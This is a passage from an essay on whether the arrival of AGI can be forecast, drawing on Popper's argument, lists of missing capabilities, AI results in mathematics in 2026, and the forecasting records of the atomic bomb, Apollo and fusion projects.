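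Some of the gaps have shrunk. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, so it would be odd to list reasoning in general as missing. AI systems also plan well enough to finish many software tasks that take a person a day or more, though METR found them weaker where success depends on judgment. Continual learning and consistency are still open problems. As Tom's Guide notes, a model doesn't automatically update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new. Developers can partly work around this by preserving a model's reasoning between requests, which greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

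The evidence on whether AI can invent hypotheses is mixed, because most of the mathematical results of 2026 answer questions that people had already asked. Hassabis's "Einstein Test" would be much harder. Developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

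There is a crude way to estimate how much such a list leaves out. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. A skeptic of near-term AGI has drawn up a separate list of six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, reliability, learning from video, data efficiency and generalization. Hassabis has also named about six, and the first three of the skeptic's are more or less on his list. That gives:

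estimated total = 6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 12

The two lists together contain nine different problems, so about three would still be missing. This estimate is unreliable. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but people in the same field read many of the same papers, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The method also can't count a gap that nobody in the field can currently name.

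### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to doubt such lists. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the idea that scholars could predict the course of history as astronomers predict eclipses. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
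3. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper defends on the grounds that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." To predict a discovery in full, a person would have to state it, and they would then already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and has then already invented it.

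Popper also gave a more technical version of the argument, meant to cover machines and whole societies as well as individuals. A perfect calculating machine predicting its own future results would have to work through the steps that lead to them, so it couldn't finish the prediction before it would have reached the results anyway.

If AGI needs a new idea, nobody can describe the whole route before someone has that idea, but people may still be able to predict the date. Someone who has forgotten the three-digit code of a suitcase can try all 1,000 codes. At five seconds each, they know they will open it within 84 minutes, even though they don't know the code. Popper's argument doesn't apply, because they are predicting when they will learn the code, not what it is. Similarly, Moore was right that chips would keep improving for decades, although the improvement depended on many inventions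 that nobody had made yet.

The argument rules out predicting what a new idea will be, but it doesn't by itself rule out predicting when the idea will arrive. To predict the date, a forecaster needs other information, such as a complete list of candidates or a past rate that seems likely to continue. If the cost depends on a method nobody has thought of, a forecaster can only guess it from what earlier methods cost.

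People can also describe an idea in part. "A way for a network to keep learning without forgetting what it knew" is a decent description of something nobody has fully worked out. And an advocate of a science of intelligence can reply that Popper's argument applies only until the last new idea is found. The rest could then be engineering, but someone would have to know that no more new ideas were needed.

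David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, applied Popper's philosophy to AGI in a 2012 essay in *Aeon*. Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, that nobody understands how they do it, and that programmers won't produce AGI by improving existing kinds of programs. He allowed that only one idea might be missing, but said it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. He has also compared extending a trend without explaining its cause to believing in magic.

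Deutsch therefore agrees with the advocates of a science of intelligence that AGI requires a theory, and with Popper that nobody can foresee the theory. The claim that AGI requires a theory has become harder to defend, because AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century, even though nobody has explained how people create explanations. Deutsch could answer that proving someone else's conjecture is different from seeing which problem matters and inventing a new kind of explanation for it. Something like the Einstein Test would be a fair way to find out whether AI can do the latter, but his answer already applies to fewer abilities than it would have in 2012.

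### Searching a list that may be incomplete

In the earlier example, a theory narrowed 1,000 designs for AGI to ten, each of which took a week to test. Suppose now that there is a 30% chance that the right design is not among the ten, because nobody has thought of it. Each of the ten then has a 7% chance of being right. As the developers test them and fail, the chance that the right one is missing goes up:

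chance that it is missing = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07 × number of designs left)

| Failures so far | Designs left | Chance that the right design is missing | Average wait if the list were certainly complete (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 38% | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 46% | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 59% | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 81% | 1 |

Each failure leaves the developers with fewer ideas to try, but because there is a 30% chance that the list is incomplete, it also makes it more likely that they need an idea that isn't on the list.

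They can still make some forecasts. The chance that they finish within eight weeks is 8 × 7% = 56%, so they can name a date by which they will probably have succeeded. But they can't name a date by which they are 95% sure to succeed, because the ten designs give them only a 70% chance in total. The average wait depends mostly on how long it takes someone to think of and test the missing design if all ten fail. If that takes a year, the average is about 22 weeks. If it takes ten years, the average is about 163 weeks.

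The search has no upper limit on its length here, which makes this case worse than the earlier one of a theory that might be wrong, where the search could last at most 1,000 weeks.

A theory therefore makes the end of the search predictable only to the extent that it can show the list is complete. For the developers to be 95% sure of finishing in ten weeks, the chance that the right design is missing from the list must be no more than 5%. A 5% chance would rise to 34% if the first nine designs failed.

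Chemists eventually got a theory of this kind. In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley found that the X-rays an element gives off reveal its place in the periodic table, a whole number now known to be the number of protons in each atom. No whole number lies between 42 and 43, so there could be no unsuspected element between those two. Moseley's work left four gaps below gold, at 43, 61, 72 and 75. Although the list was now complete, the discoveries were spread over more than twenty years, with the gap at 72 filled in 1923 and the one at 61 only in 1945. Elements 43 and 61 took longest because they have no stable form and almost none of either survives in rocks, which Moseley had no way of knowing.

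To answer this objection, a theory of intelligence would need to show, for example, that any system with a certain set of properties can learn whatever a person can. Researchers would then know that they needed nothing outside the set. They would still have to find out how hard each property is to build.

### Signs that a breakthrough is near

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that developers can't see a breakthrough coming, and that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. If they could see breakthroughs coming, they could perhaps do without a list. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Yudkowsky concludes that people need to know that reacting won't make them look foolish.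 A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, but when it rings, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. He expects every sign of AGI to be open to dispute, like the smoke.

His other main argument is that to know AGI is decades away, a person would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and people are unlikely to know that until they have nearly all of them. Until then, researchers mostly feel that they don't see how to do it, and they feel much the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. Wilbur Wright felt this way in 1901, two years before he and his brother made their first powered flight. Researchers outside the leading project may feel this way even longer, because they don't know the best current ideas.

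The expected wait for a missing idea can stay the same for years even if researchers make no mistake. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding the idea each month, however long they have already looked. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months. If they have found nothing after three years, the average remaining wait is still 20 months, and it stays at 20 months until they find the idea. If they had a complete list of candidate ideas, each failure would at least rule one out.

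Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. That prediction held for the two years, but models reached about 90% later in 2019.

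The essay relies on famous cases in which experts were too pessimistic, so it can't show how often experts make that mistake. Yudkowsky admits that people also said "decades" when it really was decades. His prediction that the signs would be open to dispute has held up better. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that after the proof in November 2026, Yudkowsky called it the result that people had most obviously named in advance as a warning sign. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers that reading, but adds that the kind of intelligence the proof required may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

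Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, distinguish easy calls from hard calls. They think it is an easy call that a technology will arrive if nothing in nature prevents it and people are working hard on it, but a hard call exactly when. Leo Szilard, for example, could warn of atomic weapons in 1939 but could not say that the first would be ready in six years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, gives some evidence that the date of AGI is a hard call. Forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

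Those forecasts were clearly poor, but the Metaculus date, now November 2030, has since become somewhat more stable. If the questions are comparable, it moved by sixteen years between 2021 and 2023 and by only about three between 2023 and 2026. Forecasters may have learned something, or AI may just have surprised them less.

In *Superintelligence* (2022), Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, was confident that people could build machines at least as smart as themselves, since brains show that such intelligence is possible. But he saw no scientific basis for predicting when. Research can stagnate for a long time, as it has on unifying the forces of physics, or speed up after a breakthrough, as it did with deep learning. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. This is consistent with his earlier view,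 because a person can estimate a probability without a scientific theory behind it, but it shows how much a single surprise can change such an estimate.

In 2013, Muehlhauser wrote an analysis for MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. He thought nobody should be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. He listed eight kinds of event that might speed up or delay it, including the end of Moore's law, a breakthrough in brain science, and a "Sputnik moment" that would start a race, which ChatGPT arguably was. The list didn't include the discovery that a network can learn so much by predicting the next word. Muehlhauser offered the eight only as examples, so the omission isn't much of a criticism of him, but it is a good example of an unknown unknown.

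Muehlhauser also tells a story about known unknowns. In a lecture in the early 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert predicted when three unsolved problems would be solved. He thought that probably everyone in the room would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that nobody would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved the last of these within about a decade, Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Hilbert got the order backwards, even though all three problems were exactly stated and he knew more mathematics than almost anyone alive.

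### Surprises that shorten the route

An idea that nobody has thought of can be a shortcut, although people usually cite unknown unknowns as a reason to expect delay. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before one was announced that year, they still expected it in 2035. thezvi points out that many forecasters don't update their numbers continuously, so their real expectation was probably a bit earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. One social media post in July guessed the date to within a day, but it also predicted that Gödel's theorem would be overturned in February 2027, so it would have been hard to know in advance to trust it.

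The mathematician Terence Tao had a good idea of what kind of proof to expect. Understanding AI reports that in March he said it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, described it as growing out of a combination of two quite different ideas. But according to a list of failed predictions quoted by thezvi, Tao guessed "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof. If the list quotes him fairly, he described the missing idea reasonably well but was 24 years off on the date, which is almost the reverse of what Popper's argument would lead one to expect.

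Early and late surprises don't simply cancel out, because a forecast of ten years can be too late by at most ten years but too early by any amount. And if AGI needs several separate ideas, the date depends on the last one to arrive. Suppose each idea has an even chance of arriving within five years, independently of the others. The chance of having them all by then is 25% if two are missing and under 2% if six are missing, the number on the skeptic's list. Finding one of the six early hardly changes the date unless it also makes some of the others unnecessary. This has happened with translation, summarizing and answering questions, which researchers treated as separate problems until large language models handled all three.

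### Allowing for delay without a list

Railway planners can't list everything that will go wrong either, but they can look at how earlier railways turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects had cost on average 45% more than their planners estimated. Under British guidance from 2004, which drew on this work, planners who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget were to add 57% to their estimates. Planners can allow for delays in the same way. They don't need to know whether the trouble will come from bad soil or a lawsuit, because the record of past projects includes both.

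Something similar has worked in AI. In 1989 the chess expert David Levy asked 43 people at the world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI reports that one of them picked the right year, 1997, while 28 named a later year and one said never. Forecasters who extended the trend in chess ratings got almost exactly the right answer without having to know what improvements programmers would make.

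Choosing which record of past projects to use is hard for AGI. If the skeptics are right that AGI hasn't arrived, nobody has finished a project of this kind. A forecaster who compares AGI to computer chess will predict a much earlier date than one who compares it to unifying the forces of physics. The record also has to come from conditions like the present ones, which can change quickly.

### When AI supplies the breakthroughs

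In mathematics, past rates of progress quickly became a poor guide to future ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than they resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. A forecast made at the end of 2025 from those earlier results would have predicted about one for 2026, which was too low by a factor of more than thirty.

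When a few people work on a hard problem, breakthroughs are rare. If AI systems work on thousands of problems at once, the number of breakthroughs could become fairly regular, and forecasters might be able to predict it without knowing what the breakthroughs will be. Insurers can similarly predict the number of house fires in a country without knowing which houses will burn.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its AI, a success rate of 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and that the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the AI wasn't mainly looking for odd cases. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human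 results over the past decade.

If OpenAI gave its AI another 4,000 problems of the same difficulty, and success on one didn't depend on success on another, chance alone would rarely put the number solved outside the range from 335 to 410. The total could be forecast very well, but not which problems the AI would solve, because each would still have only a 9.3% chance. Whether this helps with AGI depends on whether any one of several ideas would be enough or several particular ideas are needed. If any one of ten ideas would be enough and each has a 9.3% chance, the chance of getting at least one is 62%. If AGI needs three particular ideas, the chance of getting all three is less than one in a thousand.

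The success rate isn't stable yet. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, nearly five times as high. OpenAI has not released data on which problems its AI failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it is good at.

AI may also be able to find ideas that people would never have listed. Claude solved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of computation. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says that no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools it chose. Not all the results are like that. One of the most important in OpenAI's release rules out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a large part of the region where they might have existed. Leech and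 colleagues say that, by its own description, the proof makes two existing methods compatible.

It is harder to see how this would work for the gaps on Hassabis's list. Mathematicians had stated their problems exactly, many of them decades ago, and a computer can check a proof. Nobody has stated the problem of continual learning that exactly, and a developer may need a long training run to find out whether a proposed method works. The AI systems that Jaffe and Sherburn tested were efficient at AI research but invented nothing new. OpenAI's 4,000 problems also could not have included an unknown unknown, because someone had to write each problem down first.

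## Whether known science made the bomb, the moon landing and fusion power predictable

Advocates of a science of intelligence and their critics disagree first about whether a sound theory is enough to make a route predictable. The atomic bomb, the moon landing and fusion power are a better test of this than steam engines and airplanes, whose inventors started without most of the theory. Physicists knew the basic science before each of the three projects began, so if a sound theory is enough, the people in charge should have been able to predict the method, the resources, the date and what the machine would do. They predicted some of these correctly, but were badly wrong about others.

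### Atomic energy before fission

By the early 1920s physicists could calculate how much energy atomic nuclei hold, using Einstein's E = mc² and Francis Aston's accurate measurements of atomic weights. In 1922 Aston worked out that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back. But nobody knew how to release it, and guesses about when someone would find out varied widely. The mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought it could happen soon or take a century, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the Moon first. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of such predictions.

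The most famous dismissal of atomic energy came in September 1933 from Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who said that anyone who thought people could use it with the means and knowledge of the day was "talking moonshine". He had good reason. The year before, two colleagues had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used 100 trillion electron volts to release 17 million, or about six million times as much energy as it produced.

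Rutherford's remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany. While walking in London, Szilard realized that the aim wouldn't matter if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each reaction could then set off two more, and after ten rounds there would be 1,024 reactions. His idea of a nuclear chain reaction was correct, but he didn't know of any element that behaved this way. He suggested beryllium and later indium, but neither did. In December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

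That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. In January Szilard cabled the Admiralty asking it to ignore his letter.

Badash and colleagues point out that before fission was discovered, physicists already had the data to show that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. But they had only seen small pieces come off a nucleus, so the optimists hoped to make known reactions more efficient, and nobody looked for a new kind. In 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the use of their energy seemed. When he heard about fission, he said physicists had been fools not to see it.

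In 1933, physicists had a sound theory of how much energy was available but could not predict the method, cost or date of releasing it. This is a difficulty for the view that scientific understanding makes the route to a technology predictable. An advocate of that view could fairly reply that physicists did not yet have a theory of the nucleus good enough to predict fission, but no one at the time could have known that this was what they were missing.

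### From fission to a date

The forecasts did not improve immediately, but they soon did. When Robert Oppenheimer heard about fission, he "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, recounts that Enrico Fermi dismissed a chain reaction as a "remote possibility" and, when asked what that meant, said 10 percent. In April 1939, Bohr thought that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Most physicists who discussed a bomb that year expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did.

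New measurements and calculations changed their minds. In the spring of 1939, experimenters in Paris and New York found that each fission releases between 2 and 3.5 neutrons on average, so a chain reaction was possible. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, where others had assumed tons. Their work led to a report by Britain's MAUD Committee that persuaded the American government to take a bomb seriously.

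The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) records most of the forecasts that followed. The main American forecasters were Arthur Compton, a physicist who led the official reviews, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | Compton's review committee | No bomb before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | A bomb in about two years |
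| January 1942 | Compton | A chain reaction by January 1943, a bomb by January 1945 |
| March 1942 | Bush | A bomb possible in 1944 |
| November 1942 | DuPont, the chemical company | Plutonium in quantity by 1945 at best, and probably not |
| December 1942 | Bush | A bomb possible in the first half of 1945, unlikely sooner |

Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction on December 2, 1942, and the first bomb exploded in a test on July 16, 1945. Bush's last forecast was only a couple of weeks too early. By the end of 1942 a well-informed person could predict the date to within about a year, which nobody could have done in 1939. Some of this accuracy was luck, since Compton's committee predicted the right year in 1941 before it had the right physics. It had discussed only a bomb that would work with slow neutrons.

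The cost forecasts were much worse. In November 1941 Compton's committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the plants eventually cost about $1 billion. A superior wrongly told General Leslie Groves, who took over the project in September 1942, that the basic research was finished, and Groves expected the whole job to cost less than $100 million, according to his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. Bush's report in December 1942 itemized $500 million, and by the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion.

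The bomb project met its predicted date partly by exceeding its predicted cost. In May 1942 Bush's advisers had four possible ways to make material for a bomb. They couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. If each method had a 40% chance of working in time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Paying for several methods made success more predictable without any improvement in the theory.

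The Manhattan Project did need to pursue several ways of enriching uranium. Britain's MAUD Committee had recommended only gaseous diffusion, the method with the clearest theory, and dismissed the rest. But for years nobody could make a good enough barrier for the gas to pass through, and by 1944 even the British had given up on the method. The Americans cancelled the centrifuge because the machines kept shaking themselves apart, though it later became the standard way to enrich uranium. In 1944 Groves turned to thermal diffusion, which government advisers had rejected four years earlier. Nobody in 1942 had planned the combination of thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic method that produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

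### Two surprises in 1944

In September 1944 engineers at Hanford, in Washington State, started the site's first large reactor for making plutonium. It ran for a few hours, lost power and stopped. Later it restarted, and the same thing happened. Physicists worked out within days that the reactor was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons extremely well, which stopped the reaction until the xenon decayed.

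The original design had 1,500 tubes for uranium, but DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 extra as a margin of safety, which some of the physicists thought was a waste. Loading the extra tubes with uranium overcame the xenon's effect. Like the railway planners, the engineers had allowed for problems they could not identify in advance. They could not have calculated the xenon's effect beforehand, because nobody had measured how strongly it absorbs neutrons.

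The other surprise came in the spring of 1944, when physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from a reactor behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied until then. This made their planned plutonium design unworkable, so that summer they abandoned it and reorganized the laboratory around a much harder one, which a smaller group had already been studying. The early measurements were accurate, but the larger amount was made in a different way and was not quite the same material, which is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from small samples.

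The physicists also could not predict the size of the bomb's explosion very well. Scientists at Los Alamos bet on it before the test in July 1945, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, while the actual yield was about 21,000 tons.

German physicists knew the same published science and had started early. In 1942 they told their government that a bomb would probably not be ready in time to affect the war. That forecast was also right, given how much Germany was prepared to spend. So even after fission was discovered, predicting when a bomb would be ready required both a sound theory and a decision about how much to spend.

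### What the rocket equation settled

The moon landing had a better theory to start from. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the starting mass minus the final mass is the mass of propellant (fuel and oxygen) the rocket burns. Because of the logarithm, each equal increase in speed takes more propellant than the last.

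Five F-1 engines, which burned kerosene and oxygen, powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that the F-1 had a specific impulse of 304.8 seconds at high altitude. Multiplying this by the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared, gives an exhaust speed of about 2,990 meters per second. To reach a low orbit, a rocket needs to gain about 9,400 meters per second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. For a single-stage rocket with this exhaust speed, the ratio of starting mass to final mass must be e^(9,400 ÷ 2,990), or about 23, so only 4.3% of the starting mass can be anything other than propellant. If tanks and engines take up 6%, which is fairly light, the rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo.

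If the rocket has two stages, each supplying half the speed, and drops the first when it is empty, each stage ends with 20.8% of the mass it started with. Tanks and engines account for 6%, which leaves 14.8% to carry onward. Two such stages deliver 0.148 × 0.148, or 2.2%, of the starting mass, so a rocket of 3,000 tonnes could put about 65 tonnes into orbit. If the second stage burns hydrogen, with an exhaust speed of about 4,130 meters per second, the cargo rises to about 115 tonnes. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes and could put between 120 and 140 tonnes into a low orbit.

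No calculation exists for AGI comparable to those that were possible for the Moon landing. Well before President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, a person with a slide rule could show that chemical fuel was enough to reach the Moon, that the rocket would need stages, and roughly how big it had to be. This is why American engineers were already developing the F-1 rocket engine in the 1950s.

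The rocket equation determined only part of the method. NASA took until July 1962 to decide that a small craft would land while the main ship waited in orbit around the Moon. Every tonne that went down to the surface and back up needed about 2.6 tonnes of propellant. Engineers could therefore calculate how much this plan would save, but not whether two astronauts would manage to find the main ship and dock with it so far from Earth.

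### Bombs in a rocket engine

The equation also couldn't help engineers keep combustion steady. In the F-1 engine, thousands of small holes sprayed fuel and oxygen into a chamber a meter wide. Sometimes the combustion synchronized with pressure waves in the chamber and amplified them until they wrecked the engine. Combustion became unstable spontaneously in 20 of 44 full-scale tests between January 1959 and May 1960, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber.

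Nobody had a theory that could predict which design would burn steadily. In October 1962 engineers began Project First, a program that ran about 2,000 full-scale tests in four years. They tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal walls that divide the face of the injector into compartments. They also learned a good deal from smaller engines and two-dimensional models, but these could not reproduce the F-1 exactly.

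Testing for a rare failure is difficult because a run without trouble may just be lucky. The engineers therefore set off a small bomb inside the running engine, which roughly doubled the pressure for a moment, and measured how quickly the disturbance died out. With the right baffles and holes, the burning settled down by itself. NASA reports that 65 F-1 engines later flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any instability. The bomb tests gave engineers a much better reason for confidence than that record alone would, because even if each engine had a 1% chance of becoming unstable, there would be a 52% chance that all 65 worked.

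Theory had still not replaced testing more than twenty years after the first landing. Oefelein and Yang wrote in 1993 that data from full-scale tests were still the best guide to designing such engines. So the moon landing also supports LeCun's view, even though the work began with a sound equation.

NASA met the deadline in July 1969. Its engineers had estimated the cost at $10 billion to $12 billion, and its head, James Webb, raised the estimate to about $20 billion before giving it to politicians. The final cost was about $25 billion, so Webb's increase did more to make the estimate accurate than any physics did.

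Soviet engineers also had Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, but their moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its flights between 1969 and 1972. Its first stage had 30 engines, and they never fired the complete stage on the ground before launch. They also started later than NASA and had less money, so the lack of ground tests wasn't the only cause. But the comparison suggests that NASA's schedule depended at least as much on ground testing as on the rocket equation.

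### A known reaction in an unpredictable gas

Fusion joins light nuclei. The easiest reaction to achieve is between two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which produce helium and a neutron. Physicists have measured how often the reaction happens at each temperature. A bomb released fusion energy in 1952, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control it within two decades.

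In the same year the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good a fusion reactor has to be. In a modern form, the gas can keep itself hot if:

density × temperature × confinement time ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

Density is the number of nuclei per cubic meter, and temperature is in thousands of electron volts. Confinement time is how long the gas holds its heat, in seconds. A gas with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter at 15 thousand electron volts, or about 170 million °C, needs a confinement time of 3 × 10²¹ ÷ (10²⁰ × 15) = 2 seconds. Fusion therefore has a formula that, somewhat like the rocket equation, gives the performance a machine needs.

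The difficulty is the confinement time. At such temperatures the gas is a plasma, a mixture of charged particles that no solid container can hold, so engineers confine it with magnetic fields. The particles' motion changes the fields, which in turn change the motion. Swirls smaller than a millimeter carry heat out of a machine several meters across. Some last less than a millionth of a second, while the whole gas changes over seconds. Physicists know the equations for all this, but as with the rules of chess, nobody can work out all the consequences, because no computer can follow every swirl in the whole machine for long enough.

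### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams instead of magnets. The beams crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. In simulations, the capsule shrank to a fortieth of its diameter and released up to 100 times as much energy as the laser delivered, according to Science News' *Ignition Failed*. In 2009 officials promised ignition, a reaction with a net gain of energy, by September 30, 2012.

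NIF's laser delivered pulses that theoretical models predicted would be enough for ignition, according to Laser Focus World's *LASER FUSION*, but the fuel reached only about a tenth of the required conditions, Nuclear News (2013) reported. The experts who reviewed the campaign said there were too many uncertainties to predict whether the approach would ever succeed. NIF lacked most of its measuring instruments when the campaign began, and installing them took about half of the time, but better instruments would only have revealed the problem sooner.

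The capsule is so hard to predict because small errors in its implosion become large relative to the crushed fuel. To shrink to a fortieth of its radius, the surface has to travel inward by 39/40 of that radius. If one side moves 1% too slowly, it ends up out of place by almost 1% of the original radius. The final radius is only 2.5% of the original, so the error is about 39% of the crushed fuel's radius. A small flaw in the capsule or a slight imbalance between the beams can therefore ruin the shot, and a simulation has to model both accurately.

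In 2016 another government review concluded that the computer codes were "not capturing the necessary physics to make such predictions with confidence", the American Institute of Physics reported. The reviewers also thought ignition uncertain within the next five years, according to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*. That modest forecast held up, since ignition came on December 5, 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. The energy gain was about 1.5, compared with 100 in the most optimistic simulations. Firing the laser took about 300 megajoules from the grid.

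The forecasts had improved by then. The laboratory's researchers later reported that before the successful shot, a model combining simulations with data from earlier experiments had put the chance of ignition above 70%. Neither the simulations nor the data would have been enough alone. The same design could still give very different results from one shot to the next. When the team tried several times to repeat a near miss from August 2021, it got at most about half as much energy, mostly because of tiny differences between capsules.

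### ITER's formula and its calendar

ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is a tokamak, a design that holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber. It is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as is used to heat the plasma. Its designers couldn't calculate the confinement time from first principles, so they used a formula that physicists had fitted in 1998 to results from about a dozen smaller tokamaks. The formula resembles the scaling laws of AI. With everything else equal, doubling the radius multiplies the confinement time by 2^1.97, or almost four, while doubling the heating power cuts it by nearly 40%. The formula gives ITER a confinement time of about 3.7 seconds, roughly three times as long as the best earlier machines.

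As with the loss of a language model, a later fit gave a different answer. In 2021 physicists who had added newer data found that confinement increased only slightly faster than the radius, and predicted a somewhat shorter time for ITER. Nobody will know which fit is better until ITER runs, and the date for that keeps moving. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the changes:

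| When planners set the date | Planned start |
|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 2016 |
| 2011 | 2019 |
| 2012 | 2020 |
| 2016 | 2025 |
| 2024 | 2034 |

ITER's planned start slipped by eighteen years over a period of about thirteen years. This slightly overstates the delay, because the early dates were for a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the latest is for the start of more than two years of serious research with a more complete one. ITER (2024) says the old test would have had "relatively minimal scientific value". It also says that the 2016 plan had the machine reaching full current in 2033, so the real delay since that plan is several years rather than nine.

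These delays came largely from faulty or late components, the pandemic and poor management, which an independent report in 2014 called "a malaise", so they are little evidence of how well physicists understand plasma. Even with a perfect theory of plasma, ITER would still need the same parts. But if physicists had had that theory before they designed ITER, they might have built a smaller and cheaper machine, or skipped ITER and built a power station.

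In 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. NIF has since raised its record to 8.6 megajoules, still a small fraction of the energy its laser draws. Private companies promise power stations within about a decade, and some are building tokamaks with stronger magnets, which allow the machine to be much smaller. The companies may be right, but they rely on the same kind of fitted formula as ITER.

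### Why the forecasts differed

| Project, and when people made the forecast | Method | Cost | Date | Performance |
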